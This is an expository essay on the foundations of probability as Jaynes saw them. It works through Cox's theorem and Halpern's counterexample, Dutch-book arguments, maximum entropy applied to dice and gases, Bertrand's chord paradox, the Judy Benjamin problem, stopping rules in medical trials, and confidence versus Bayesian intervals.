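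A frequentist with records of the 100 patients can count the 42 without any theory. Jaynes made the stronger claim that anyone who uses numbers to express how plausible something is, even for one patient without any records, must combine those numbers as if they were proportions.

### Cox's theorem

He based this claim on R. T. Cox's 1946 theorem. The AI researcher Peter Cheeseman called the theorem the "strongest argument" for using standard probability theory. Jaynes reports that when Cheeseman recommended Bayesian methods to his field in 1988, 26 critics wrote 62 pages of replies.

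*Cox's Theorem and the Jaynesian Interpretation of Probability* (Terenin and Draper, 2015) lists three requirements in Jaynes's version of the theorem. Plausibilities must be real numbers. They must agree qualitatively with common sense, so that, for example, a conclusion becomes more plausible when the evidence for it does. The reasoning must also be consistent, meaning that the order in which we consider the statements makes no difference, we use everything we know, and the same information always leads to the same numbers.

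Write c(A | I) for the plausibility of A given information I, without assuming that it is a probability. For the patient to have a fever, she must have been resting, and given that she was, her temperature must be above 101. So there should be some function F, as yet unknown, with

c(A and B | I) = F( c(B | I), c(A | B and I) ).

Now take three statements. Let x be the plausibility of C, y that of B given C, and z that of A given both. We can combine C with B and then add A, or combine B with A and then add C. Both routes lead to the plausibility of the same statement, so they must agree:

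F(F(x, y), z) = F(x, F(y, z)).

Mathematicians call this the associativity equation. Cox proved that if F is smooth enough and increases with each of its inputs, the equation has only one kind of solution. There is always an increasing function G for which

G(F(x, y)) = G(x) × G(y).

If we replace every plausibility c by p = G(c), the ranking of statements stays the same and the product rule holds. Certainty must then have the value 1, because if we already know B, "A and B" is as plausible as A. Impossibility can be 0 or infinity. If we choose infinity, the scale runs from 1 upwards and measures implausibility. This scale is equally consistent but less convenient.

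Next comes the word "not". The more plausible A is, the less plausible not-A should be, so c(not-A) is some decreasing function f of c(A). Denying a statement twice brings us back to it, so f(f(u)) = u. "A and B" must also have the same plausibility as "B and A" when we work out both using f and the product rule. Cox showed that these conditions leave only

u^α + f(u)^α = 1

for some constant α. If we raise every plausibility to the power α, the product rule still holds and the sum rule becomes true as well.

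So the theorem proves that we can turn any sensible measure of plausibility into a probability by changing its scale, not that every such measure already is one. *Lectures on Probability, Entropy, and Statistical Physics* (Caticha, 2008) compares this to choosing a temperature scale. Many scales rank bodies correctly from cold to hot, but the absolute scale makes the laws of heat simplest. Odds are another scale for plausibility. A bookmaker would combine odds of s to 1 and t to 1 as s × t / (1 + s + t), which looks nothing like the product rule. For the resting patients, the odds are 1.5 for rest and 2.33 for a high temperature given rest, which combine to 0.724. Odds of 0.724 to 1 are the same as a probability of 0.42.

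The minimum rule satisfies the associativity equation even when we give it the conditional plausibility that Jaynes asked for, so that F(x, y) is the smaller of x and y. It also can't be turned into ordinary probability by rescaling. Didier Dubois and Henri Prade gave an example of this in 1990, and *The Geometry of Knowing* (2026) shows that choosing the minimum in Cox-style axioms leads to a rival system called possibility theory. Cox's theorem excludes the minimum by assuming that F increases with each of its inputs. If the doctor is 60 per cent confident that the patient has been resting, the minimum makes her 60 per cent confident of a fever whether her confidence in a high temperature given rest is 70 or 99 per cent. This waste of information is a good reason to avoid the rule, but it isn't the self-contradiction that Jaynes alleged.

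### Halpern's counterexample

Some of Cheeseman's critics objected that Cox had assumed F to be differentiable, and Jaynes answered that the mathematician János Aczél had removed that assumption long before. But Cox's and Aczél's proofs shared a more serious gap. The associativity equation follows only for numbers x, y and z that are the successive plausibilities of some actual chain of statements. If there are only finitely many statements, there are only finitely many such chains, and the equation need not hold for any other numbers.

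The computer scientist Halpern (2011), in *A Counterexample to Theorems of Cox and Fine*, used this gap to build a system of plausibilities that meets Cox's conditions without being equivalent to probability. It has twelve possible cases in four groups of three. Each case has a weight, and nearly all the plausibilities are ordinary proportions of weight. In the last group, Halpern moved a tiny amount δ from one case to another, but only for plausibilities whose given information leaves all three cases of that group open. The four groups then fix four values of F:

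- F(3/5, 5/11) = 3/11
- F(5/11, 11/19) = 5/19
- F(3/11, 11/19) = 3/19
- F(3/5, 5/19) = (3 − δ)/19

Combining 3/5, 5/11 and 11/19 gives 3/19 if we start with the first pair and (3 − δ)/19 if we start with the last pair. So F breaks the associativity equation, and no change of scale can repair it. But reasoning with these numbers never gives one statement two different plausibilities, because no chain of statements among the twelve cases has those three plausibilities in a row.

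The counterexample weakens the proof more than the case for using probability. Halpern had to keep δ very small to preserve the ranking of plausibilities, and he conjectures that every system that meets Cox's conditions without being a probability is in some sense close to one. He also writes that he is not suggesting that anyone abandon probability, which has many other justifications.

Halpern had said that Cox overlooked the need for the equation to hold for all numbers. He withdraws this criticism in a sequel, *Cox's Theorem Revisited*, accepting a correction from Paul Snow, who had found that Cox explicitly assumed in 1946 that it does. Halpern thinks this makes the theorem less persuasive. Associativity and smoothness together already force F to be multiplication on some scale, whether or not F has anything to do with plausibility, so Cox had assumed much of what he wanted to prove.

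### Repairs

Jeff Paris gave a rigorous proof of Cox's theorem in 1994 by adding a *density* assumption: for any three numbers between 0 and 1, there must be a chain of statements whose plausibilities, each given the statement before, come as close to those numbers as we like. This requires infinitely many statements. Terenin and Draper point out that most correct versions of the theorem therefore don't apply even to a roll of two dice. That is awkward for Jaynes, who insisted that every problem must begin with a finite set of possibilities. Terenin and Draper also describe his own proof as incorrect.

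One way to make the theorem cover the fever is to add statements. If the doctor also has plausibilities for an endless series of coin tosses, there are enough chains for the theorem to apply. Halpern objects that she must then have opinions about tosses that never interested her. He also describes a version in which no single problem has to be infinite, but the same F must apply to every possible problem. He considers this perhaps the most reasonable repair. It suits Jaynes, who wanted rules for a robot that reasons about anything, because such a robot needs a rule for "and" that works for both fevers and dice. This repair still excludes people who have only a few grades of confidence, such as "unlikely", "even" and "likely".

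Terenin and Draper replace density with an axiom about repetition, which says that a method of reasoning that works for one situation must also work for two separate copies of it. Applying the axiom repeatedly takes us from one roll of two dice to as many rolls as we like, and the probabilities of these longer sequences fill the gaps between those available from a single roll. They find it striking that repeated events, the core of the frequentist view, can replace density in a theorem about reasoning. The repetitions are only imaginary, though, so the theorem doesn't depend on any actual long run of trials.

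The most radical repair is Van Horn's *From Propositional Logic to Plausible Reasoning* (2017), which doesn't assume that plausibilities are numbers, or even that we can always rank them. It has four requirements: logically equivalent statements are equally plausible, defining a new term changes no plausibilities, adding irrelevant information changes none either, and if X implies Y but Y doesn't imply X, then X is less plausible than Y. From these Van Horn proves that plausibilities behave exactly like fractions, and which fractions they are. Of the combinations of true and false that fit the information, a statement's probability is the share in which it is true. If we know only that at least one of A and B is true, three combinations are left, and the patient has a fever in one of them, so the probability of a fever is 1/3. This is Laplace's ratio of favourable cases to possible ones,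 which Van Horn derives instead of assuming.

Van Horn's theorem applies only if we can put everything we know into definite statements, and he leaves open whether we always can. It also implies that if we know nothing that connects one patient with another, seeing 99 fevers in a row does not change the probability that the next patient has one. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap rejected the same way of counting because it makes learning from experience impossible. Van Horn would say that we do know something that connects the patients and should include it among the premises. That is reasonable, but the hard part of the problem is then choosing those premises.

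Van Horn's approach also partly explains why plausibility should be a single number. If it is, we can compare any two statements. The doctor must be able to say whether a fever in her patient is more plausible than snow in Oslo on the first of December, less plausible, or exactly as plausible. Halpern calls this a strong assumption. Glenn Shafer (not the Dan Shafer of the fever example) rejected it and developed a theory that uses intervals instead. According to Halpern, Jaynes himself conceded in an appendix to his book that a system in which some plausibilities can't be compared might be a reasonable alternative. Requiring consistency doesn't settle the matter, because a person can consistently decline to compare two things. The choice between single numbers and ranges matters most when we have very little information, as with Ellsberg's urn.

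### Losing whatever happens

Ramsey and de Finetti derived the same rules from betting. In de Finetti's set-up, as Terenin and Draper describe it, a person names a price for a ticket that pays a fixed sum if some statement is true, and her opponent then decides whether to buy the ticket from her or make her buy it from him. A *Dutch book* is a set of such bets on which she loses whatever happens.

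Suppose that the doctor uses the minimum rule. She is 60 per cent confident that the patient has been resting and 70 per cent confident of a high temperature if so, which makes her 60 per cent confident of a fever. She therefore names these prices:

- $6.00 for a fever ticket, which pays $10 if the patient has a fever.
- $4.20 for a rest ticket, which pays $7 if the patient has been resting.
- $7.00 for a conditional ticket, which pays $10 if the temperature is above 101. If the patient has not been resting, the bet is off and the buyer gets the money back.

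Her opponent makes her buy the fever ticket and buys the other two from her. These are her gains and losses:

| What they find | Fever ticket | Rest ticket | Conditional ticket | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not resting | −$6.00 | +$4.20 | $0 | −$1.80 |
| Resting, above 101 | +$4.00 | −$2.80 | −$3.00 | −$1.80 |
| Resting, not above 101 | −$6.00 | −$2.80 | +$7.00 | −$1.80 |

The other two tickets together are worth exactly as much as the fever ticket. Anyone can buy the rest ticket for $4.20 and, if it pays, spend the $7 on the conditional ticket, ending up with $10 if there is a fever and nothing if there isn't. So the doctor has priced the same thing at both $6.00 and $4.20. If she used the average of 60 and 70 per cent, she would ask $6.50 for the fever ticket and lose $2.30. Her opponent has no guaranteed profit only if she asks $4.20, the price the product rule gives. If she asked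 less, he would profit by reversing all three bets.

De Finetti showed that a person whose betting prices allow no Dutch book must follow all the usual rules of probability except the one for adding up infinitely many separate cases. This argument rules out the minimum rule without Cox's assumption that F always increases. It also works for a finite number of statements, so Halpern's counterexample doesn't affect it.

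One objection to the betting argument is that nobody forces the doctor to bet, and a person who loses money on foolish prices has been imprudent, which is not obviously the same as having unreasonable beliefs. Ramsey replied that the loss is only a sign of the fault, which is that her valuation depends on how someone describes the options to her. This is a fault even if no money changes hands, because her $6.00 and $4.20 are two different opinions about the same fever. His reply seems right as far as it goes, and it is very close to Cox's requirement that every route should lead to the same answer.

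The betting argument doesn't work against someone who names two prices. If the doctor will buy the fever ticket only at $3 or less and sell it only at $6 or more, her opponent can't guarantee that she loses money, even though no single number describes her confidence. De Finetti's set-up rules this out by making her buy and sell at the same price. The betting argument therefore assumes, as Cox's first requirement does, that a single number describes her confidence.

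### Two consistent doctors

Neither argument shows whether 60 and 70 per cent were sensible numbers. Suppose a colleague with the same information also puts the probability that the patient has been resting at 60 per cent, but puts the probability of a high temperature, given rest, at 5 per cent. His probability of a fever is 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03, and hers is 0.42. Both satisfy Cox's rules, and no opponent can make a Dutch book against either of them. As Caticha says, we can use the rules to calculate the probabilities of complex statements from those of simpler ones, but they don't provide the simpler ones.

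De Finetti required only that the two doctors learn consistently from the thermometer. Jaynes thought that at least one of them must have made a mistake, but Cox's theorem doesn't determine which. He needed another principle for finding the right probability, and his best-known illustration of it was a die for which we know only the average throw.

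## A die known only by its average

In lectures at Brandeis University in 1962, Jaynes posed a problem that Predictive Science Lab's *The Principle of Maximum Entropy for Discrete Random Variables* restates. Someone has thrown a die many times, and we learn only that the average number of spots was 4.5, not the 3.5 we might expect from an honest die. We have to assign a probability to each face on the next throw.

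Jaynes wanted the distribution that fits the known average of 4.5 and assumes as little as possible beyond it. Laplace's rule of treating cases as equally probable, which philosophers now call the *principle of indifference*, doesn't fit, because six equal probabilities give an average of 3.5. Cox's rules don't pick out a single distribution, because countless distributions obey them and average 4.5. Giving the four and the five a probability of one half each would produce the right average, but it would rule out a six without evidence.

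To compare distributions in this respect, he used a measure of uncertainty that Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, published in 1948. The *entropy* of six probabilities is

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + p₆ log p₆),

with natural logarithms. If one face is certain, H is 0. If all six are equally probable, H is log 6, or about 1.79, and no other distribution over six faces has as much. Jaynes's rule of maximum entropy is to choose, among the distributions that fit the information, the one with the largest H.

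We can find it for the die without much mathematics. Start with any distribution that averages 4.5. Take a tiny probability ε from the one and another ε from the three, and give both amounts to the two. The total and the average stay the same, but H changes by about

ε × (log p₁ + log p₃ − 2 log p₂).

If the bracket is positive, this move raises the entropy, and if it is negative, the opposite move does. At the maximum it must be zero, which means that p₂/p₁ = p₃/p₂. The same argument works for any three neighbouring faces, so each face is more probable than the one before it by the same factor r:

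p_k = r^k / (r + r² + … + r⁶).

This is the exponential form of the solution. An average of 3.5 requires r = 1. An average of 4.5 requires r to be about 1.449, which gives probabilities of 0.054, 0.079, 0.114, 0.165, 0.240 and 0.347 for one to six spots.

### Counting sequences

These numbers can also be justified by counting the possible orders of throws, without using the idea of uncertainty. An average of 4.5 over 20 throws means a total of 90 spots. Ten fours and ten fives give that total and can come in 184,756 different orders. Five each of threes, fours, fives and sixes also give it, and can come in about 11.7 billion orders. The whole-number counts nearest to Jaynes's solution are one one, two twos, two threes, three fours, five fives and seven sixes. They can come in about 168 billion orders, more than any other counts with the same total.

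As the run lengthens, the logarithm of the number of orders, divided by the number of throws, approaches H. Maximizing entropy therefore gives the frequencies that can arise in the most ways. The notes titled *maximum entropy* also discuss a distribution that rises in a straight line, from 0.024 for a one to 0.310 for a six. It also averages 4.5 and looks similar to Jaynes's, but in a thousand throws Jaynes's frequencies can arise in tens of millions of times as many orders.

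The problem is that the count gives every sequence of throws the same weight. As Ana's case showed with the coin, this is a much stronger claim than giving every face the same probability on one throw. It describes the knowledge of someone who is sure that the die is fair. She would put the probability of an average of 4.5 or more in a thousand throws at less than 1 in 10⁷⁷. If it happened anyway, she would expect the frequencies within that run to be close to Jaynes's, but she would still give a six a probability of 1/6 on the next throw, which is the throw Jaynes asked about. Most of us would conclude instead that the die is loaded, and the probability of a six on the next throw would then depend on how it is loaded.

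### Certain of 3.5

Kenneth Friedman and Abner Shimony turned this difficulty into a general objection in 1971. To see it, we can ask for the probability that the next throw is a three or a four. Before we learn the average, maximum entropy gives 1/3. If we then learn that the average was 4.5, it gives 0.114 + 0.165, or about 0.28. By symmetry, an average of 2.5 also gives 0.28, and every average other than 3.5 gives less than 1/3.

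The sum and product rules require our present probability to be a weighted average of the probabilities we would have after each possible report. Every report other than 3.5 would give a probability below 1/3, so the average can equal 1/3 only if we were certain from the start that the report would be 3.5. Someone who knows nothing about a die would therefore have to claim to know its long-run average exactly. Friedman (1973), in *Replies to Tribus and Motroni and to Gage and Hestenes*, called this a "difficulty verging on inconsistency".

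He was answering, among others, Tribus and Motroni, whose *Comments on the Paper "Jaynes's Maximum Entropy Prescription and Probability Theory"* argued that the result showed that the rule is consistent with Bayes's theorem. They were right that there is no contradiction, since a person who is certain that the average is 3.5 can obey every rule of probability, but nobody should be that certain about an unknown die.

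A better reply is that an expected value is a property of a probability distribution, not of the die, so "the expected value is 4.5" isn't an event that could have had a probability beforehand. Caticha (2012), in *Entropic Inference*, blames the method's paradoxes on a failure to distinguish four kinds of constraint. The reply works if someone simply tells us which expected value to adopt, but not for the Brandeis die, where 4.5 is an average of throws and could have had a probability beforehand. Uffink (1996) found Jaynes's argument for turning an observed average into a constraint on probabilities unsatisfactory, and pointed out that other ways of doing so give very different answers. The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld had shown in 1986 that no Bayesian who treats the throws as exchangeable could arrive at Jaynes's predictions for this die.

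The alternative is to start with a prior over the ways the die might be loaded and apply Bayes's theorem. Frieden (1985), in *Dice, entropy, and likelihood*, did this and got answers that "depart radically" from Jaynes's. The size of the difference depends on the prior. The table shows two cases, both for a very long run that averaged 4.5. In one, we start by treating every possible set of six probabilities as equally probable. In the other, we know that the die came from a cheat who makes sixes more frequent and leaves the other five faces equally likely.

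| Starting point | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum entropy | 0.054 | 0.079 | 0.114 | 0.165 | 0.240 | 0.347 |
| Every loading equally probable | 0.062 | 0.078 | 0.103 | 0.153 | 0.261 | 0.342 |
| A cheat who favours sixes | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.500 |

The top two rows are so close that Jaynes's answer is reasonable for somebody who knows only the average, though most people know more than that about dice. The bottom row doesn't count against his answer, because the cheat's habits are extra information.

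### Wolf's dice

Jaynes thought the method was most useful when it failed. His example came from the Swiss astronomer Rudolf Wolf, who threw a pair of dice 20,000 times in the nineteenth century and wrote down every result. *Wolf's Dice* reprints the record. The white die averaged 3.5983, a little above the 3.5 expected from a fair die, so Jaynes worked out the maximum entropy distribution for that average and compared it with the counts.

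| Face | Wolf's count | Fair die | Maximum entropy from the average | With both defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,246 | 3,333 | 3,059 | 3,287 |
| 2 | 3,449 | 3,333 | 3,164 | 3,393 |
| 3 | 2,897 | 3,333 | 3,272 | 2,824 |
| 4 | 2,841 | 3,333 | 3,384 | 2,914 |
| 5 | 3,635 | 3,333 | 3,500 | 3,731 |
| 6 | 3,932 | 3,333 | 3,621 | 3,851 |

The maximum-entropy prediction from the average fit the throws badly. Its chi-squared, the usual measure of misfit, is 199, compared with 271 for a fair die, and chance alone would rarely produce a value above about 11. On Jaynes's view, such a misfit means that something else constrains the throws, and the pattern of the misfit is a clue to what it is. Here, threes and fours, which are on opposite faces, both came up far less often than predicted.

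So he asked how people make dice. It is easy to give a bar an accurate square cross-section, but harder to cut it to the right length. A die that is slightly too long between the three and the four will land on those faces less often. The maker also hollows out the spots, so the six side is lighter than the one side and tends to land on top, which would explain the high average. When Jaynes added the shortage of threes and fours as a second constraint alongside the average, chi-squared dropped to about 9.4. Chance would produce a misfit at least that large about one time in forty, so the die may have had some smaller defect as well.

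A Bayesian comparison supports the two explanations, even though it is easy to think of two explanations after seeing six numbers. A model with only two such defects makes Wolf's counts several thousand times as probable as a model that lets the six faces have any probabilities at all. But Jaynes found the defects because he knew how dice are cut, and an ordinary test of fairness would also have shown that threes and fours were too rare. Maximum entropy gave him a definite prediction to compare with the counts. In his book, Jaynes likewise argued that we learn most from induction when its predictions are wrong, because a successful prediction only confirms what we already knew.

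### Gases

The die was a simplified version of the problem that had led Jaynes to the rule. In that problem, the possible arrangements of the molecules in a gas, which physicists call *microstates*, take the place of the six faces, and energy takes the place of the number of spots. If we know only the average energy, the same derivation gives a microstate of energy E a probability proportional to e^(−E/kT), where T is the temperature and k is a constant of nature. Physicists had used this formula since Ludwig Boltzmann and Willard Gibbs, and most tried to justify it from the way molecules move. Jaynes (1957), in *Information Theory and Statistical Mechanics*, derived it as the best estimate from incomplete information, "whether or not the results agree with experiment". On this view, entropy measures how much we don't know about the microstate once we know quantities such as the volume and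 the energy.

The standing objection is that a gas's behavior doesn't depend on what we know about it. Coffee goes cold whether or not a physicist is uncertain about its molecules. Frigg (2008), in *A Field Guide to Recent Work on the Foundations of Statistical Mechanics*, describes a rival definition that goes back to Boltzmann, in which entropy is a property of the system itself, independent of anyone's knowledge. It depends on how large a share of the possible microstates look the same from the outside as the actual one.

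*An Undergraduate Reading Of: Macroscopic Prediction by E.T. Jaynes* explains Jaynes's answer, which starts from the fact that such experiments are repeatable. An experimenter who repeats a measurement controls the volume, the energy and a few other quantities, but not the microstate, which is different every time. If she still gets the same result, the quantities she controls must be enough to predict it. The gas spreads out because nearly all the microstates that fit those quantities lead it to spread out, not because of what she knows. The entropy counts the microstates that fit.

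The experimenter chooses which quantities to control, so one gas can have two entropies. Suppose there were two kinds of argon that nobody had yet learned to separate. A chemist who mixed them would calculate no change in entropy. A later chemist with a membrane that lets only one kind through would calculate an increase, and could have obtained work from the mixing. Neither would make a false prediction about the experiments she can do.

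This is a convincing account of what entropy is, but a less convincing explanation of why a gas behaves as it does. The explanation assumes that the actual microstate is not one of the rare ones that behave differently, and that is a fact about the gas rather than about our knowledge of it. Believers in physical chance could likewise say that the smooth spread of launches in coin tossing is a physical fact. Physicists have not settled the matter, and Frigg reports that statistical mechanics still has no generally accepted framework.

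### Bertrand's chord

Jaynes's claim that the same information gives everyone the same probability has a standard counterexample, which the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand published in 1889. Bertrand asked for the probability that a chord drawn at random in a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle that just fits inside the circle. Each side of the triangle is half a radius from the centre, so any chord that passes closer to the centre is longer.

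- If every distance from the centre, from zero to one radius, is equally probable, the answer is 1/2.
- If one end of the chord is fixed and every position of the other end on the circumference is equally probable, the other end has to fall in the middle third, so the answer is 1/3.
- If every position of the chord's midpoint inside the circle is equally probable, the midpoint has to fall in a circle half as wide, which has a quarter of the area, so the answer is 1/4.

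All three follow from the principle of indifference, which seems to refute the principle. Jaynes (1973) replied in *The Well-Posed Problem* that we should be indifferent between *problems* rather than between events. He pictured the chord as a long straw that someone tosses onto a circle on the floor. The question doesn't include the circle's size or exact position, so if it has an answer, the answer can't depend on either.

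The distribution of chords must have the same form in a smaller circle with the same centre, since any straw that crosses the small circle also crosses the big one. This rules out 1/3 and leaves a family of distributions in which the probability of a long chord is (1/2)^q, for some positive number q. The answers 1/2 and 1/4 correspond to q = 1 and q = 2. If the circle is moved slightly to one side, most of the same straws still cross it, and the distribution must again have the same form. Only q = 1 meets this requirement, so the answer is 1/2.

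The argument also predicts what happens when people toss real straws. Any way of tossing straws that doesn't give Jaynes's distribution must give different distributions on circles in slightly different places, and a person who can hardly hit the circle doesn't have the skill to do that. Jaynes and Charles Tyler stood and tossed broom straws onto a five-inch circle. After 128 hits, the chord lengths agreed with the prediction, with an "embarrassingly low" chi-squared. The experiment was small and they knew what they hoped to find, but it was large enough to tell the answers apart. They should have seen about 64 long chords if the answer was 1/2, 43 if it was 1/3 and 32 if it was 1/4, and chance would usually shift these counts by only five or six.

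### The critics of Jaynes's solution

The philosopher Nicholas Shackel, in *Bertrand's Paradox and the principle of indifference*, distinguishes two strategies for resolving the paradox. One is to say that Bertrand asked several questions at once. The other, which Jaynes chose, is to show that Bertrand's question has a single answer. Shackel concludes that Jaynes's symmetry requirement fails to resolve the paradox, and that there is no reason to think any other version of this strategy will succeed.

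Alon Drory makes a more specific objection, reported in R-bloggers' *failures and uses of Jaynes' principle of transformation groups* (2015). He argues that turning to face north instead of east changes the observer, whereas moving the circle concerns the experiment itself and relies on one particular way of throwing straws. Drory suggests throwing darts first and then impaling the straws on them.

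A version of this shows what can go wrong. If we throw darts evenly over the floor, count only those that land inside the circle, and let each straw swing to a random angle around its dart, the probability of a long chord is about 0.61, which isn't on Bertrand's list. The probability is the same whatever the circle's size or position, so the method has all the symmetries that Jaynes asked for in words. His calculation doesn't cover it because a dart that counts for one circle may not count for another.

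Jaynes was right about broom straws but wrong to think that Bertrand's wording leads to that case. He held that the answer can't depend on anything the question leaves out. But the question also leaves out how we select the chords, and no answer holds for every method. By his own standard, Bertrand's problem has no solution because the answer would have to meet too many requirements.

Jaynes accepted this conclusion for a similar puzzle. A glass holds a mixture of wine and water that is at least half wine. What is the probability that it is at least three-quarters wine? If we treat every proportion of wine between 1/2 and 1 as equally probable, the answer is 1/2. If we do the same for the ratio of water to wine, between 0 and 1, the answer is 1/3. Jaynes saw no unambiguous way to apply his method, and suspected that no solution could satisfy all the requirements. In such a case, two people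 with the same information can assign different probabilities without either making a mistake.

Seidenfeld found the same weakness in maximum entropy. Suppose we also record whether each six on the Brandeis die lands with its rows of spots closer to north–south or east–west. There are now seven cases instead of six, and if we maximise the entropy over them with the average still 4.5, the probability of a six rises from 0.347 to 0.420, although we have learned nothing. Defenders reply that we should measure entropy relative to a starting distribution, which would give each kind of six half the weight of another face. This fixes the example, but somebody has to choose the starting distribution, and nobody knows how to do that for the wine.

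### Judy Benjamin

Bas van Fraassen objected to this relative form of the rule, which tells us to change our probabilities as little as possible when we learn something new. In his 1981 example, the film character Private Judy Benjamin is lost in a swamp. Half of it is Red territory and half is Blue, and each half has a headquarters area and a Second Company area. She gives each of the four areas a probability of 1/4. Then her base radios that if she is in Red territory, the odds are 3 to 1 that she is in its headquarters area.

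Most people think that she should still give Blue a probability of 1/2, since the message was only about where she would be within Red. The rule gives 0.533. It would also have raised Blue's probability for any other odds except evens. If she knows that the base is about to send her some odds of this kind, she can therefore expect Blue's probability to rise whatever they are, which a consistent reasoner can't do. This is very close to Friedman and Shimony's objection.

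There is some support for 0.533. If the base had told her that she was not in Red's Second Company area, Bayes's theorem would have raised the probability of Blue from 1/2 to 2/3, and the real message is a weaker version of that one. Counting supports it too. If a thousand soldiers landed at random in the swamp, and three-quarters of those in Red were in the headquarters area, that split would be less of a coincidence if fewer of them had landed in Red.

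But the message was about one soldier, and nobody counted a thousand. Adam Grove and Joseph Halpern argued in 1997 that she should ask how the base came to send the message, then apply Bayes's theorem as usual. Under natural assumptions about how it was sent, the probability of Blue stays at 1/2. Their advice seems better than the rule. We needed the same approach in the card puzzle, where the meaning of "the ace of spades" depended on whether the holder was answering a question or volunteering the information.

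### Where priors come from

Subjective Bayesians conclude from such cases that logic alone can't supply a prior. Jaynes replied that people do successfully rely on equal cases. They bet money on poker odds calculated by treating all deals as equally probable. In the nineteenth century, James Clerk Maxwell used similar reasoning to predict the viscosity of gases without any data on the movements of single molecules. His prediction of how viscosity depends on density seemed to contradict common sense, but experiments confirmed it. These are good examples, but with shuffled cards and colliding molecules there is a physical reason for the symmetry. Caticha, who shares most of Jaynes's views, similarly points out that the makers of games of chance create the symmetry on purpose. He thinks that probabilities will always have a subjective element, because translating information into numbers takes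 judgement, and that only the rules for changing probabilities are fully objective.

How much this matters depends on the amount of data. Suppose one person begins by treating every possible loading of a die as equally probable, while another is as confident that it is fair as if she had seen each face come up 100 times in 600 throws. After Wolf's 20,000 throws of the white die, the first gives a six a probability of 0.197 and the second gives it 0.196. If they had seen only 20 throws, seven of them sixes, they would give it 0.31 and 0.17. Neither could then persuade the other without discussing what they knew about dice before the first throw.

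## A medical trial with 70 cures in 100 patients

Wolf's 20,000 throws would bring two people with different priors to nearly the same probability for a six. But standard statistical methods can lead two researchers with exactly the same data to different conclusions. In Jaynes's example, two medical researchers, whom we can call Nora and Omar, gave the same treatment in different hospitals. Nora had money for 100 patients and decided beforehand to stop there. Omar had staked his reputation on the treatment and decided to continue until his results showed a cure rate definitely above 60 per cent, however many patients that took. Neither would falsify data. Both stopped after 100 patients, with 70 cures.

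Jaynes thought it was common sense to draw the same conclusion from both trials. Frequentists judge a method by how often it would mislead people who used it repeatedly, and Nora and Omar used different methods. Jaynes objected that this makes the conclusion depend on "the private thoughts that went through the experimenter's mind". He imagined a dozen physicists who agree to end an experiment at a certain point, each for a different private reason. By frequentist logic, they should analyse their one experiment in a dozen ways and publish a dozen conclusions.

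### Nine cures in twelve

The difference is easier to calculate in a smaller trial, a textbook example that Dennis Lindley and L. D. Phillips discussed in 1976. Suppose the old treatment cures half of all patients, and Nora and Omar each report nine cures and three failures with the new one. Nora had planned to treat 12 patients, while Omar had planned to stop at the third failure, which came with his twelfth patient.

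A *p-value* is the probability of getting a result at least as favourable as the actual one if the new treatment is no better than the old. For Nora, that means 9, 10, 11 or 12 cures. If the cure rate is one half, all 4,096 possible sequences of 12 results are equally probable, and 299 of them contain at least nine cures, so her p-value is 299/4,096, or 0.073. For Omar, it means that the third failure comes at the twelfth patient or later, so the first 11 patients include no more than two failures. This happens in 67 of the 2,048 possible sequences, so his p-value is 0.033. Many researchers call a result *significant* if its p-value is below 0.05, so Omar has a significant result and Nora doesn't.

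Now write θ for the cure rate. The likelihoods are:

- Nora: 220 × θ⁹ × (1 − θ)³
- Omar: 55 × θ⁹ × (1 − θ)³

Nine cures and three failures can come in 220 orders, but only 55 of them end with a failure, as Omar's trial had to. Neither number depends on θ, so both cancel in Bayes's theorem. If we start by treating every cure rate from 0 to 1 as equally probable, the probability that the new treatment cures fewer than half of patients is 0.046 after either trial. A sceptical doctor might instead start as if she had already seen nine cures in 18 patients, which makes rates near one half more probable. She would get 0.14 after either trial.

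Jeffreys had made a related complaint in 1939. Nora's p-value includes the probabilities of 10, 11 and 12 cures, none of which happened. Jeffreys pointed out that including such results can lead us to reject a true hypothesis "because it has not predicted observable results that have not occurred".

Jaynes is right about what these 12 patients tell us, because Omar's plan had no effect on whether any of them recovered. But Jaynes's argument holds only if Omar reports all his results and his decision to stop doesn't depend on anything relevant that he leaves out. If he ran five trials and published only the best, or stopped because a colleague told him about deaths elsewhere, a Bayesian would have to take that into account.

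### What an interval promises

Researchers usually report a range for the cure rate as well as a single estimate. A 90 per cent *confidence interval* is calculated by a method whose ranges would contain the true value 90 per cent of the time over many repeated trials. A 90 per cent *Bayesian interval*, also called a credible interval, is a range that contains the true value with probability 0.9, given the prior and the data from this one trial.

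People often read a confidence interval as if it were a Bayesian one. Morey, Hoekstra, Rouder and colleagues (2014) tried to correct this and other common beliefs in *The Fallacy of Placing Confidence in Confidence Intervals*. Richard Morey was struck by how clearly Jerzy Neyman, who invented confidence intervals in the 1930s, understood their limits. The mistake often does no harm because the two intervals are nearly the same. For 70 cures in 100 patients, the usual 95 per cent confidence interval is 61 to 79 per cent, and the Bayesian interval from a flat prior is about 60 to 78 per cent.

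*Confidence Intervals vs Bayesian Intervals* (Jaynes, 1976) gives an example where the two kinds of interval differ badly. A chemical protects a device completely for an unknown time θ. Once the chemical runs out, the device fails at random, on average one unit of time later. The problem is to estimate θ from three devices that failed at times 12, 14 and 16. θ can't be more than 12, because one device had failed by then.

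The average lifetime should be about one unit longer than θ, so a natural estimate of θ is 14 − 1 = 13, which is impossible. In 90 per cent of samples of three devices, the average lifetime exceeds θ by between 0.17 and 1.85. Subtracting these from 14 gives a 90 per cent confidence interval of 12.15 to 13.83, which contains only impossible values of θ. As promised, 90 per cent of the intervals this method produces do contain θ. But about one sample in forty gives an interval of only impossible values, and the engineer can see from her data that hers is one of these.

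*How long will my machine last?* (2023) works through the Bayesian solution. With a flat prior, the probability density of θ is proportional to e^(3θ) up to 12 and zero above that. The shortest range that holds 90 per cent of the probability is 11.23 to 12.

A frequentist can reply that Jaynes chose a bad method for constructing the interval. The shortest of the three lifetimes contains all the information in the sample about θ. It exceeds θ by less than 0.77 in 90 per cent of samples, so 11.23 to 12 is also a valid 90 per cent confidence interval, and it is less than half as long as the first. Jaynes acknowledged that the frequentist and Bayesian methods then agree. The example shows that a method can be right 90 per cent of the time and still give an interval that isn't sensible, but it doesn't refute confidence intervals. The frequentist also needs a rule for which summary of the data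 to use, and Jaynes pointed out that a single number with all the relevant information doesn't always exist.

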